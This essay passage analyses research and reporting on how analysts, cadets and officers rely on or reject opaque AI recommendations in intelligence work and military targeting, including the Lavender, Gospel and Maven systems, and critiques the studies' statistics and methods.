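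Other people adapted. A signals intelligence collector found that a system was good at flagging things a person might miss but poor at classifying them, and kept using it for flagging. Analysts who understood a system could tolerate its errors because they knew why they occurred. This is closer to calibrated reliance than to paralysis or algorithm aversion. In another story, search and rescue planners had no reason to hesitate because they knew too little about a mapping tool to notice that its output was wrong.

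Nine stories are too few to show how common any of these reactions is. Dorton and Harper also asked for defining events, which people are more likely to remember than routine work such as checking a label. None of the stories included time measurements.

The clearest example of reluctance to decide is an anecdote that Dorton and Harper heard during the same research. An aircraft carrier was training off the coast of Virginia. While a watch team's supervisor was briefly out of the room, a junior member of the team reported a dangerous aircraft to the tactical action officer. The officer nearly called the crew to battle stations, but realised from the ship's location, the distance and other intelligence that the aircraft could not be there.

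The junior sailor did not know that the software was set to label each contact as the most dangerous type it could not rule out. Under that setting, a distant aircraft that was 98 per cent likely to be an airliner but might be a bomber would be labelled a bomber. The sailor mistook the contact's precautionary label for a finding. A line of text explaining the setting might have prevented the mistake.

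Afterwards, the sailor was afraid to make decisive calls. The officer lost trust in the sailor, the supervisor and the whole team. It took them nearly half of the deployment to win it back. Dorton and Harper add that this loss of trust might have made the officer hesitate over a real threat, but they do not report that this happened.

The story is mainly about trust between people. The sailor had believed the software too readily, and the later fear probably came from making a serious mistake in front of a senior officer. Bad information from a human source might have had the same effect. But the story suggests how opacity could cause hesitation long after the original recommendation. A hidden setting leads to a public mistake, and the person who made it becomes reluctant to report anything. An hour-long experiment would not detect this delayed hesitation.

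Experiments, however, can test whether people behave as they say they do. Hood (2023), in *The Devil You Don't Know*, found that experienced professionals were more accurate when AI recommendations came with more explanation. They also said they relied on those recommendations more, but they did not. Interviews such as Dorton and Harper's may therefore exaggerate how much an explanation changes what people do.

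Participants who considered themselves experts engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated algorithms. When professionals could choose how much explanation to see, they were more accurate whichever level they chose, and they disliked the AI less. Participants who did not consider themselves experts were more likely to accept recommendations when the format changed each time. Hood's key findings concern acceptance, accuracy and engagement, and do not show whether anyone took longer to decide or failed to decide.

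### What officials ask for before acting

Analysts also have to anticipate what their readers will demand. Hughes and colleagues consulted 30 analysts, assessment staff and other British officials through interviews and focus groups. They then ran an election security exercise in which 16 senior officials discussed assessments based on made-up outputs from a machine-learning classifier.

The officials examined AI findings much more closely than they usually would other intelligence. All were uncomfortable with models that nobody could interpret, and they asked for corroboration from sources that people could understand. A minority wanted technical details, such as how developers had trained the model. The officials generally trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to say why. They would use its findings to start an investigation, but not as the only basis for high-stakes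 action.

An official who orders an investigation because of an AI finding has made a decision, and possibly the right one. The exercise shows that officials want more evidence, which could cause delay, but not that they couldn't decide without it. The classifier was fictitious, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching. Officials might ask for more proof in front of observers than in private.

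Hughes and colleagues suggest that analysts spare officials the technical details by reducing a model's test results to its accuracy and past consistency, then combining these into one rating. Officials could ask for more information or attend a short expert briefing before an important meeting. This might speed up the meeting, but the official would receive a single rating from the analyst, much as the analyst received a single score from the machine. Dorton and Harper observe that a commander would probably not trust an analyst who offered only ".79" as justification for a finding.

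A 2022 study by Knack, Carter and Babuta for the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, considered how much detail to show analysts. In UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*, Anna Knack said that machine learning could help analysts act much more quickly by filtering out irrelevant information. She added that it was hard to give users the right amount of information about a model's performance, so that they trusted it neither too much nor too little. Her remarks describe what the software could do for analysts and do not measure how fast they decide.

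Hughes and colleagues cite the study as showing that AI is likely to be most useful for processing, sorting and prioritising large amounts of data. An opaque system may cause no hesitation in these tasks, where the greater danger is an error of omission. If the software wrongly discards an intercepted message, the analyst never sees it and has nothing to deliberate over.

### Language models and records inside the agencies

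Intelligence agencies are now giving analysts AI tools that can both search and write. The CIA plans to put AI "coworkers" on its analysts' platforms to help them draft and edit judgements, according to ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026). The Cipher Brief reports that the agency's OSIRIS platform already uses large language models to summarise open-source material and answer analysts' questions. Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, has said that analysts are experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite the output of such systems.

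Checking a language model's summary is different from checking a label on an image. Hughes and colleagues write that analysts can verify what a language model says only if it cites its sources accurately. If a summary cites an intelligence report, the analyst can open the report, and if it supports the claim, she no longer needs to know how the model found it. But she may not have time to check everything.

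Suppose an analyst receives an AI summary with 20 citations, each of which takes two minutes to check. Checking them all would take 40 minutes. If five are wrong and she checks five at random, which takes ten minutes, she has about an 81 per cent chance of finding at least one error. If just one is wrong, her chance of finding it is 25 per cent. A quick sample can therefore expose a careless summary, but it gives her little assurance about any particular claim. If her conclusion depends on three of the claims, she should check those first and then consider whether another check is worth the time, since her commander may need the answer before she finishes.

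A separate opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that Directive 505 is only a partial answer and that sourcing standards should also cover the data analysts give a model, the prompts they use and their reasons for choosing that model. Records of these would help a reviewer reconstruct how an analyst reached a conclusion, but unless the software kept them automatically, the analyst would have more to write before reporting the conclusion.

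Agencies may have better evidence about their own analysts than any that is public. Directive 505 requires them to audit their AI systems and enter the models in a central registry, but the audits and registry are for intelligence personnel, not outside researchers. Much about which systems analysts use, how well those systems work on real targets and how often analysts overrule them remains classified. The audits also cover the software's performance and compliance, not how long people take to decide. To measure hesitation, an agency would have to record when a label appeared, when the analyst consulted other sources and when she decided, separately from the time her report spent waiting for approval.

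## Security professionals and cadets given algorithmic advice

Intelligence agencies do not publish how often their analysts overrule software, but researchers have run experiments on American national security professionals, who made forecasts with advice from an algorithm, and on cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who identified aircraft with advice from an AI system. The advice came without reasons. Both groups tended to keep their own first answers, which is different from being unable to decide. The published figure for the cadets' "algorithm aversion" is probably much too high.

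### How far people move towards an algorithm

The idea that people distrust algorithms goes back at least to 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl argued that formulas predicted better than human experts, and the experts were sceptical. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) tested the idea by giving participants identical numerical advice, telling some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people.

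They measured the weight on advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the gap between the two. An analyst who first puts the chance of a coup at 40 per cent, sees a forecast of 70 per cent and then settles on 49 per cent has moved 9 of the 30 points, a weight of 0.3.

A weight of 0.3 is typical of earlier research, in which people moved on average 30 to 35 per cent of the way towards another person's estimate. They would usually have been more accurate if they had moved halfway.

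Members of the public relied on algorithms more than that research might suggest. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight. On average, they moved their guesses 45% of the way toward the estimate if the label credited an algorithm and 30% if it credited other people. The gap was similar when participants predicted the chart positions of songs (37% against 21%) and whether one stranger would find another attractive and amusing (38% against 26%). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

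These participants knew almost nothing about the algorithm. For the song forecasts, they read only that "an algorithm estimated" a particular rank. A lack of explanation therefore does not always stop people from using advice, at least when only a raffle ticket is at stake. In a further experiment, 671 people received an estimate either from one person or from an algorithm that drew on the guesses of 314 people. They moved 24 per cent of the way towards the individual's estimate and 34 per cent of the way towards the algorithm's, which was still too little because the combined guess of 314 people deserved far more weight than their own.

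Participants also valued their own judgement more than a stranger's. When staking a bonus, 88 per cent chose a statistical model over another participant's estimate, but 66 per cent chose the model over their own. Professionals have more reason than most people to prefer their own estimates.

### Seventy national security professionals

For their fourth experiment, Logg and colleagues recruited 70 national security professionals through email lists, with the help of a US government employee. Their average age was 46, all but three were men, and most worked for the government, directly or as contractors. The comparison group was 301 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The professionals made forecasts at work more often than the online group, but they averaged only 3.7 on a scale from 1 ("barely ever") to 7 ("multiple times a day"), so many of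 them did not forecast constantly at work.

Everyone guessed the weight of the man in the photograph and made three forecasts, then saw advice and could revise their answers. The advice on the forecasts was the average from an online forecasting tournament, which the researchers could truthfully attribute to either an algorithm or the forecasters. The last column of the table gives the advice's Brier score, which measures error from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete certainty in the wrong outcome.

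| Question | Advice | What happened | Brier score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Tesla deliver more than 80,000 battery-powered cars in 2016? | 20% | No, it sold 76,230 | 0.08 |
| Will a North American country, the EU or an EU member impose sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage before the end of 2016? | 12% | Yes, on 29 December | 1.55 |
| Will the United Kingdom invoke Article 50, the formal step towards leaving the EU, before July 2017? | 54% | Yes, on 29 March | 0.42 |

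The online group again gave more weight to advice labeled as coming from an algorithm than to advice labeled as coming from people. The professionals gave little weight to either, less than the usual 0.3. The difference between the groups in how they treated the two labels was statistically significant (p = 0.025) but small.

The professionals discounted algorithmic advice, but they treated human advice in much the same way, so they were not discounting it because it came from a machine. They may have been too confident in their own forecasts. Hood later found that people who considered themselves experts engaged only grudgingly with sophisticated algorithms, which could have the same cause.

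#### Did ignoring the algorithm make them less accurate?

The professionals and the online group were about equally accurate when the advice came from people, but the online group was more accurate when it came from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues attribute this difference to the professionals' refusal to use the algorithm's advice.

The difference in scores is real, but its explanation is less certain because the advice turned out to be inaccurate. Its average Brier score over the three forecasts was 0.68, worse than the 0.5 someone would have scored by answering "50 per cent" to every question. The question about cyber sanctions contributed most to the poor score, because the tournament had put the chance at 12 per cent and a government then acted in the last days of the year.

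The advice therefore helped or hurt depending on the question and the person's initial forecast. Suppose a forecaster began at 40 per cent on both the Tesla and the sanctions questions and gave the advice a weight of 0.3. Her Tesla score would improve from 0.32 to 0.23, but her sanctions score would worsen from 0.72 to 0.94. She would have scored better overall by ignoring the algorithm.

The professionals could not have known which forecast would fail, so none of this makes their behaviour wise. An average of many forecasts is usually a good guide, and a person who disregards it over hundreds of questions should expect to lose accuracy. Three events are too few to show how much accuracy these professionals lost, or would lose in their own work.

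The experiment also does not show whether opacity affected how the professionals used the advice. Neither group saw how the algorithm reached its numbers, so there was no better-informed group for comparison. The professionals might have used the advice more if they had seen the tournament's record, or they might still have kept their own forecasts.

### Friend or enemy within seconds

Unlike a forecaster, who can adjust a probability by a few points, an air-defence operator has to treat an aircraft as either a friend or an enemy. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave that choice to 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The Russian and Chinese samples included only city residents.

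Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and found out after each one whether they were right. Ten test rounds followed, five easier and then five harder. Participants had either 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft that was partly hidden, and in the harder rounds they could not see one of the three features at all.

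After most answers, a teammate offered a recommendation. The researchers described the teammate as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested and trained for the task or still being tested and trained. The participant saw a reminder of her first answer and could keep or change it. In one of the nine conditions, the team could not be reached and the first answer stood.

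The researchers decided at random whether each recommendation was right, so the advice was correct about half the time, however well tested the adviser was said to be. Because there were only two possible answers, the advice should also have matched the participant's first answer in about half the rounds, giving them no reason to reconsider.

Participants switched answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The adviser already agreed with them in half of those rounds, so the overall rate makes them look more stubborn than they were. If nobody abandoned an answer that the adviser shared, participants switched in roughly 46 per cent of the rounds where the adviser disagreed.

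Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in how experience with AI affects reliance on it. They predicted that people who knew nothing about AI would be wary of it, those who knew a little would trust it too much, and those who knew a lot would be more discriminating. After they adjusted for other differences, the chance of people switching their answer on an AI's advice was 20 per cent among those with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 per cent among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most.

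Less skilled participants also switched more often. Those who got every practice aircraft wrong switched their answers after more than 25 per cent of AI recommendations, compared with 18 per cent for those who got them all right. Participants also switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, when they had less to check the advice against. That effect is small, and the participants had nothing at stake, but it weighs against the idea that people resist recommendations they cannot verify.

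The average participant identified 2.65 of the 5 practice aircraft correctly, which is barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice or ignoring it. Horowitz and Kahn's later work with cadets gives a reason to expect trained personnel to do this task differently, although they had defended using the general public by saying there was no such reason.

### West Point cadets and young civilians

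In 2025, a team that included both researchers gave the task to 236 West Point cadets. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) reported the results. The team compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The team looked for automation bias in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's answer. Cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9 per cent of trials (20 of 516), compared with 9.0 per cent for civilians (143 of 1,592). These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When the team considered only wrong recommendations and adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians. By either calculation, cadets followed wrong advice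 less than half as often as civilians.

The cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the civilians, so they had better grounds for sticking to an answer. The gap remained after the team adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

The cadets also paid more attention to what they knew about the adviser. They switched in 8.5 per cent of trials when it was supposedly well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not, and they hardly distinguished between an AI and a human. Among the civilians, the rates were nearly the same for well-tested and untested advisers, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. (The team's summary statistics show about twice as much switching in both groups, and the reason for the discrepancy is unclear.)

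The analyst with the satellite image would do well to behave like the cadets. If she cannot learn why the software chose "launcher", she can at least ask how thoroughly anyone has tested it. But in the game, the description was unrelated to the quality of the advice, so paying attention to it could not improve the cadets' results.

#### Whether training explains the difference

Training may not explain the cadets' results, although the headline in Defense One credits it. The team did not compare cadets before and after a course, or trained cadets with untrained ones. West Point selects its students, and they may have been more careful or more skilled when they arrived. The cadets did know more about AI than the original participants. Thirty-three of the 236 cadets answered both questions of a short AI quiz correctly, compared with 25 of the 9,000 original participants.

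Timing is also a problem, because the civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar to many people. The team acknowledges that this exposure explains some of the cadets' greater knowledge, but argues that the average person has changed little and that the aircraft task has not changed at all. The argument is plausible for the task but less convincing for attitudes to AI, and a new civilian sample would have avoided the problem. The civilians also came from nine countries, whereas the cadets were all training for one army.

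Michael Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". The cadets are also future officers in their early twenties, not intelligence analysts, and they knew that no aircraft would crash if they were wrong.

### What the 44 per cent counts

The cadets did no better than the civilians on algorithm aversion, according to the published results. The team defined aversion as rejecting the AI's advice when it was right, which happened in 44.4 per cent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 per cent of the civilians'. Taken at face value, the figures mean that future officers reject good advice more than ten times as often as they follow bad advice.

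The team probably misdescribes the analysis as covering only easier rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and 44 per cent of rounds came with AI advice, which makes about 519 trials. The AI should have contradicted the cadet in only half of these, or about 260, but the analysis contains 516 trials, nearly all the easier rounds with AI advice. The civilian figures show the same pattern.

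| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice (estimate) | 519 | 1,580 |
| Trials in the team's analysis | 516 | 1,592 |
| Trials with correct advice, if half were correct | 258 | 796 |
| Trials recorded as algorithm aversion | 229 | 718 |
| Aversion as a share of trials with correct advice | 89% | 90% |
| Accuracy in practice | 77% | 52% |

When there are only two answers and the AI is right, it contradicts a participant only if the participant is wrong. All 229 trials could therefore be genuine rejections only if the cadets were wrong at first in at least 89 per cent of the trials with correct advice. Guessing would have made them right about half the time, and during practice they had been right 77 per cent of the time. Time pressure and partly hidden aircraft would have reduced their accuracy, but it is very unlikely that it fell to 11 per cent or less.

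The most likely explanation is that the 44 per cent includes trials that show agreement with the AI rather than aversion to it, because the cadet correctly identified the aircraft, the AI agreed and the cadet kept her answer.

The 516 trials could instead be those in which the AI contradicted the cadets, which should number about 519 over all ten rounds, easy and hard. In that case, the aversion figure would not include any agreement. Only the trial-by-trial data could settle this, but the published error rates fit the easier rounds much better. Twenty errors in half of 516 trials is 7.8 per cent, and 143 errors in half of 1,592 is 18.0 per cent. Both are close to the 8.3 and 18.2 per cent that the team calculated separately for wrong advice in the easier rounds. If the 20 errors had come from all ten rounds, the cadets' rate would have been nearer 4 per cent.

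The error would also explain why such different groups had nearly identical scores. About half of all trials had correct advice, and most people kept their first answer most of the time. Any group that rarely switched would therefore score a little under 50 per cent, whatever its members thought of algorithms. A participant who never read the adviser's messages would score about 50 per cent for aversion and zero for automation bias. The team concluded from this comparison that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them more open to good advice, and that conclusion needs better evidence.

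#### How much aversion there could have been

The true figure must be lower, but the published counts give only a rough ceiling. If the cadets' first answers were as accurate in the easier rounds as in practice, they were wrong in about 59 (23 per cent) of the 258 trials with correct advice. Even if the cadets had rejected the advice in all 59, that would be 11 per cent of the 516 trials. If time pressure had cut their accuracy to 60 per cent, the ceiling would be about 20 per cent.

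It is harder to estimate how often the cadets refused a correction when they had the chance. Subtracting the 229 supposed refusals from 258 leaves 29 trials in which a cadet accepted a correction. But 258 is an estimate, and if chance had instead produced 245 trials with correct advice, the same subtraction would leave only 16. The cadets might have accepted most of the corrections they received or very few.

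In one analysis of the earlier survey of 9,000 people, Horowitz and Kahn used a stricter measure. They counted a good use of advice only when a participant switched from a wrong answer to a right one, and a bad use only when a participant switched from right to wrong. Among people who had done poorly in practice, the share of good uses rose from about 50 per cent for those with the least background in AI to nearly 70 per cent for those with more. Agreement with the advice cannot inflate this measure, but the measure excludes participants who kept their answers, so it does not show how many refused good advice.

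A better measure would be the under-reliance rate, which counts only correct advice that contradicts a participant's first answer. The team could presumably calculate it from its existing data.

The team warns that even a correct count could not separate distrust from self-confidence. The cadets also had little to gain from this adviser. A cadet who performed as she had in practice and always kept her first answer could expect to be right 77 per cent of the time, while one who always followed the AI would be right 50 per cent of the time. The cadets could not have known this, since they were told nothing about how often the advice was right.

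### No way to leave the question open

In both experiments, people did not take up advice, but neither experiment offers evidence that anyone was unable to decide. The professionals who barely changed their forecasts had still made them, and the cadets who kept their first answers had still identified the aircraft.

The aircraft task was unlikely to produce evidence of decision paralysis, because participants could only keep or change their answers. In the original survey, participants made 80,158 decisions about whether to switch across 90,160 rounds, almost exactly the eight-ninths of rounds that should have included advice. Either every participant who saw a recommendation made a final choice, or the data omit those who did not.

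The researchers also do not report how long people thought after seeing the advice. The 10- and 7-second limits applied to identifying the aircraft, and a cadet who agonised over the AI's answer before keeping her own would look the same in the results as one who dismissed it at once. Similarly, a professional who left a forecast at 40 per cent would have given the advice a weight of zero, whether he rejected it instantly or after half an hour of worry.

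Nine of the 70 professionals (13 per cent) and 19 of the 301 online participants (6 per cent) did not complete all four forecasting tasks. These numbers are small, busy people abandon surveys for many reasons, and no evidence connects the missing answers with the algorithm.

The aircraft experiment could test for paralysis if it let participants refer an aircraft to a supervisor and kept timing them after the recommendation. To find out whether opacity was the cause, the researchers could tell some participants which feature the AI had relied on and show the others only its recommendation.

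## Approving strikes recommended by AI systems

An officer who receives a recommended target has to decide whether to attack it, often with civilians nearby, whereas the West Point cadets only had to say whose aircraft they were looking at. In two experiments, Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from an AI system than when it came from people. Testimony from the war in Gaza suggests less reluctance. One intelligence officer described checks that took about 20 seconds. Both accounts can be true, because a person can prefer human advice and still approve most of what a machine recommends, but neither describes anyone who was unable to decide.

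### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky reconstructed the interface and functions of a real military AI targeting system and tested the replica on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The project plan, the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes simulated decisions in which participants assess intelligence about a target from either an AI system or human analysts. The researchers wanted to know whether people would defer to the AI because it seemed objective, or prefer the analysts because they worried about the AI's limits and about accountability for mistakes.

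In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that study participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system, especially if a strike would cause high collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property). He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, but he notes that this is a single study with clear limitations.

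More detailed information removed the difference between the two sources. According to a reader's comment under Schneier's post about the study, the strike scenarios in the second experiment included three pieces of source data. The study's abstract calls such additions "explainable AI" and says they reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation of the recommendations.

Another reader of Schneier's post, Clive Robinson, pointed out that someone who is shown a system's inputs cannot tell whether the system has withheld others. Suppose a screen lists three phone calls between a man and known militants but omits that he drives an ambulance, which would explain the calls. The list would make a recommendation to strike him more persuasive but no more likely to be right.

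It also matters whether the difference disappeared because officers approved more AI-recommended strikes or fewer human-recommended ones. In a hypothetical example, officers approve 70 per cent of strikes based on human intelligence and 60 per cent of those based on AI. Source data could eliminate the aversion to AI either by raising the AI figure to 70 per cent or by lowering the human figure to 60.

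#### What a preference for human sources leaves open

Shereshevsky's essay and the abstract show which source participants preferred but give no approval rates, so it is hard to tell how much protection the preference offers. If participants approved 95 per cent of strikes recommended by human sources and 88 per cent of those recommended by the AI, they would show aversion to the AI while still approving most of its recommendations.

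This kind of comparison can show that officers do not defer more to a machine, but not whether they examine advice from either source properly, because they might approve bad advice from both. To test for automation bias in the stricter sense, researchers would have to include some false targets, with visible evidence that they were false, and count how many strikes on them the participants approved.

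The reported results are about approval, not delay. The researchers apparently also measured certainty, since the reader who described the source data listed technological literacy as a factor in how certain participants were of their decisions. Low certainty is weak evidence of hesitation, because an officer can have serious doubts and still answer at once. The same reader listed three factors that raised approval but are unrelated to the quality of the intelligence: vengefulness towards the adversary, being male and conservative politics.

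### Australian cadets and labels on video

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues gave 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy a task that allowed much less time to think than approving a strike from a written scenario. Each cadet acted as the gunner of a remotely controlled weapon, protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. In each of 12 video clips, about 20 seconds long, a stranger approached or walked past a friendly soldier. The cadets could shoot by moving a crosshair and clicking a mouse, but their orders allowed it only after they had positively identified hostile intent.

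In some clips the stranger had a gun, and in others a camera or a phone. The researchers added boxes and labels to some of the clips to imitate object-recognition software, and made some of the labels wrong. The labels, whether right or wrong, had no statistically significant effect on whether the cadets made the correct decision.

Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets relied on their own eyes. The researchers had warned them that labels could be inaccurate, which may have led some to ignore the labels altogether. The cadets may also have trusted their senses more than an unfamiliar technology, even if they thought the labels were probably right. The West Point cadets behaved similarly, mostly keeping their first answers, but in this study the labels added very little when a cadet could plainly see a rifle.

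The cadets did need help in some clips. If the published estimates come from a standard logit model, they imply that cadets watching the sharper footage of a stranger leaving a cabin chose correctly about 93 per cent of the time when he had a rifle, but only about 29 per cent when he had a camera, so most of them shot the man with the camera. In the sharper clips of a stranger walking past, about 95 per cent of decisions were correct, so labels could improve them only slightly.

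The analysis averages the effect of labels across clips with and without weapons, so it could miss a benefit in the camera clips. In the sharper cabin clips, the estimated effect of correct labels was zero, but the margin of error was wide enough to include a change of about ten percentage points in either direction for an evenly balanced decision. The experiment is therefore better evidence that these cadets paid little attention to labels than that labels make no difference.

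The experiment is an awkward test of paralysis because a clip ended if the cadet did not shoot. A cadet who was still undecided after 20 seconds would look the same in the data as one who had decided not to fire, and would be marked correct if the stranger was holding a camera. Dobos and colleagues report how accurate the decisions were but not how long they took. But the mistakes in the camera clips were shots, so the cadets' main problem there was firing too readily.

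### Lavender and the 20-second check

Reports from Gaza describe far larger numbers of decisions. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) recounts two investigations by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. The first, in November 2023, described Habsora (the Gospel), a system that suggests targets to analysts. Aviv Kochavi, a former military chief, had said that target production rose from 50 a year to 100 in a day during an operation in May 2021. His figures are for suggested targets, not strikes.

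The second investigation, in April 2024, drew on six Israeli intelligence officers and described Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Responsible Statecraft reported that Lavender gave every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100. The officers said it marked as many as 37,000 people in the early weeks of the war. One officer described spending about 20 seconds checking each proposed target and adding nothing except a "stamp of approval".

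The 20-second figure has been applied more widely than the evidence supports. A passage from *Black Box Warfare*, quoted by a reader under Schneier's post, refers to reports that "many operators" approved suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. The Conversation makes clear that the source was describing what he or she would personally do. One person's account is good evidence that very fast checks happened, but not that they were typical.

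The reported volume of names makes fast checks plausible. Spending 20 seconds on each of 37,000 names would take one person about 206 hours, and spending ten minutes on each would take almost 6,200. A team of 20 working ten hours a day would need about one day for the short checks and a month for the longer ones. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has established that officers reviewed every name. The Conversation also cites an Israeli intelligence officer who said that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

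#### The military's answer

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) dispute this account. In June 2024, the military described Lavender as a database for organising and cross-referencing intelligence, and said that a person's inclusion did not establish that they were a lawful target. It said that analysts had to investigate the Gospel's suggestions independently and get an authorised officer's approval. In a statement published in the NZ Herald, the IDF said the tools had, if anything, made the process more accurate and minimised collateral damage.

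Tal Mimran, a specialist in military technology and law, told SIGNAL Media that in deliberations he had taken part in, a team of experts weighed the intelligence, the risks, the expected military gain and the legality of an attack. Mimran regards the Gospel as a support tool whose recommendations commanders may disregard.

AI's role in Israeli targeting was still disputed in 2026. After the release of *NAZA*, a film about the subject, the Israeli military repeated that trained people, not AI, make targeting decisions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*. Ben Daniel argued in +972's *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. In GZERO Media's *What Israel's use of AI in Gaza revealed about their civilian harm* (2026),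 Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson said American officials had told her that Israel was not breaking the laws of armed conflict but was leaning towards autonomous processes.

Much of the military's answer describes what the rules required, so it does not contradict the officer's account of what happened at one desk. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) found the two accounts at least partly compatible, and raised the question of whether anyone analysed and vetted a target after the machine's "first look". Records of how long reviewers spent, what they consulted and how many names they rejected would answer that question much better than another statement of the rules.

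A high rate of agreement between analysts and software could be misleading. *Israel's Targeting AI*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, reports that the IDF's stated goal was a "complete match" between the Gospel system's recommendation and a human analyst's before a strike. A match is weak evidence unless the analyst reaches her answer before seeing the software's. RUSI also doubted that the system was as sophisticated or autonomous as media reports implied.

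### Maven and the war against Iran

The American equivalent is Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to apply AI to intelligence. The United States and Israel began a military campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. *Iran conflict as a testing ground for AI warfare systems* (Kozlowskyj, 2026) describes the campaign as the first large-scale use of generative AI targeting systems against a sovereign state. Georgia Tech (2026) cites a Washington Post report linking Maven to 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

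A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but that figure doesn't show how long an officer spent on each. Many teams can work in parallel, and planners may have prepared part of the list long before the war. A faster process could mean that software gathered the images and matched weapons to targets more quickly, leaving officers as much time to decide as before, or it could mean that officers had less time. The total doesn't indicate which of these happened or how many recommendations commanders rejected.

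A Georgia Tech article describes evidence that an American cruise missile hit a girls' school next to an Iranian naval base and killed about 175 people, most of them students. An American intelligence failure may have caused the strike, but the article does not establish that an AI recommendation led to it. It argues that the results of decision-support systems in war depend more on how armed forces are organised than on the technology.

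### Why the same officer might refuse in a survey and approve in a war

Participants in an experiment can refuse a strike without keeping anyone waiting for the next target or having to explain a short list to a superior. In a war, an officer who takes ten minutes over each name may fall behind everyone else in the room. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that there is less room for deliberation when commanders associate success with the speed and scale of targeting.

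The decisions also come at different stages. Participants in the Israeli experiments decided whether to approve a strike, while the officer in the Lavender report described checking a proposed target. An analyst who expects a commander and a lawyer to review the case later may feel able to check it quickly, and the commander may assume that the analyst has already checked it carefully. Each assumption seems reasonable, but if both people make them, a target could be approved without anyone having examined it closely.

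Rules on acceptable error may matter most. According to +972's sources, an internal assessment found that about one in ten of Lavender's identifications was wrong. No outside body has audited that figure. Two sources also alleged that early rules allowed attacks expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians along with one junior operative. The IDF replied that it does not carry out a strike when the expected collateral damage is excessive in relation to the military advantage (Fortune, 2024).

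If commanders had decided to tolerate one wrong identification in ten, an officer who approved a name in 20 seconds might not trust the software at all. She would be applying her superiors' policy, and her speed would be poor evidence of automation bias. The Lieber Institute's *Algorithms of War* (2024) quotes an Israeli intelligence source who told +972 that someone in the army had judged civilian deaths worth accepting. Georgia Tech likewise concludes that lax Israeli rules of engagement probably mattered more than automation bias.

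Strict approval rules can prevent a strike even when no AI is involved. David Deptula recalled in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that a four-star general had to approve every bomb in the early stages of the war in Afghanistan. The restrictions once led the United States to pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. Deptula blames policy for the missed strike, not a lack of intelligence or technology. If an opaque AI system had been involved, an observer might easily have blamed its opacity.

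Practice can also make an officer less cautious. If one identification in ten is wrong and she checks ten thoroughly, she has about a 35 per cent chance of finding no mistakes. She may reasonably feel that the checks are wasting her time, although about 100 of the next thousand names will still be wrong. A participant who sees only a few scenarios does not get enough practice to become careless in this way.

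The software may also determine which options an officer sees. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, imagines a targeting screen full of buildings and aircraft with only minutes of fuel left. The AI highlights one building, and the commander's choice narrows to whether to hit it. An officer in that position might distrust the software and still choose from the options it presents. Rosen and Anderson-Samways similarly argue that a system has already framed the decision by the time a person formally authorises force.

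Some of the contrast could come from the survey itself. A reader of Schneier's post wondered whether the Israeli participants would have answered differently if they had not been under scrutiny. Soldiers who know that the public is arguing about AI and civilian deaths might want to appear careful. This could explain the whole pattern only if it affected their answers about AI-sourced strikes more than their answers about other strikes, which is plausible because the public argument was largely about AI.

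### When refusing a strike is a mistake

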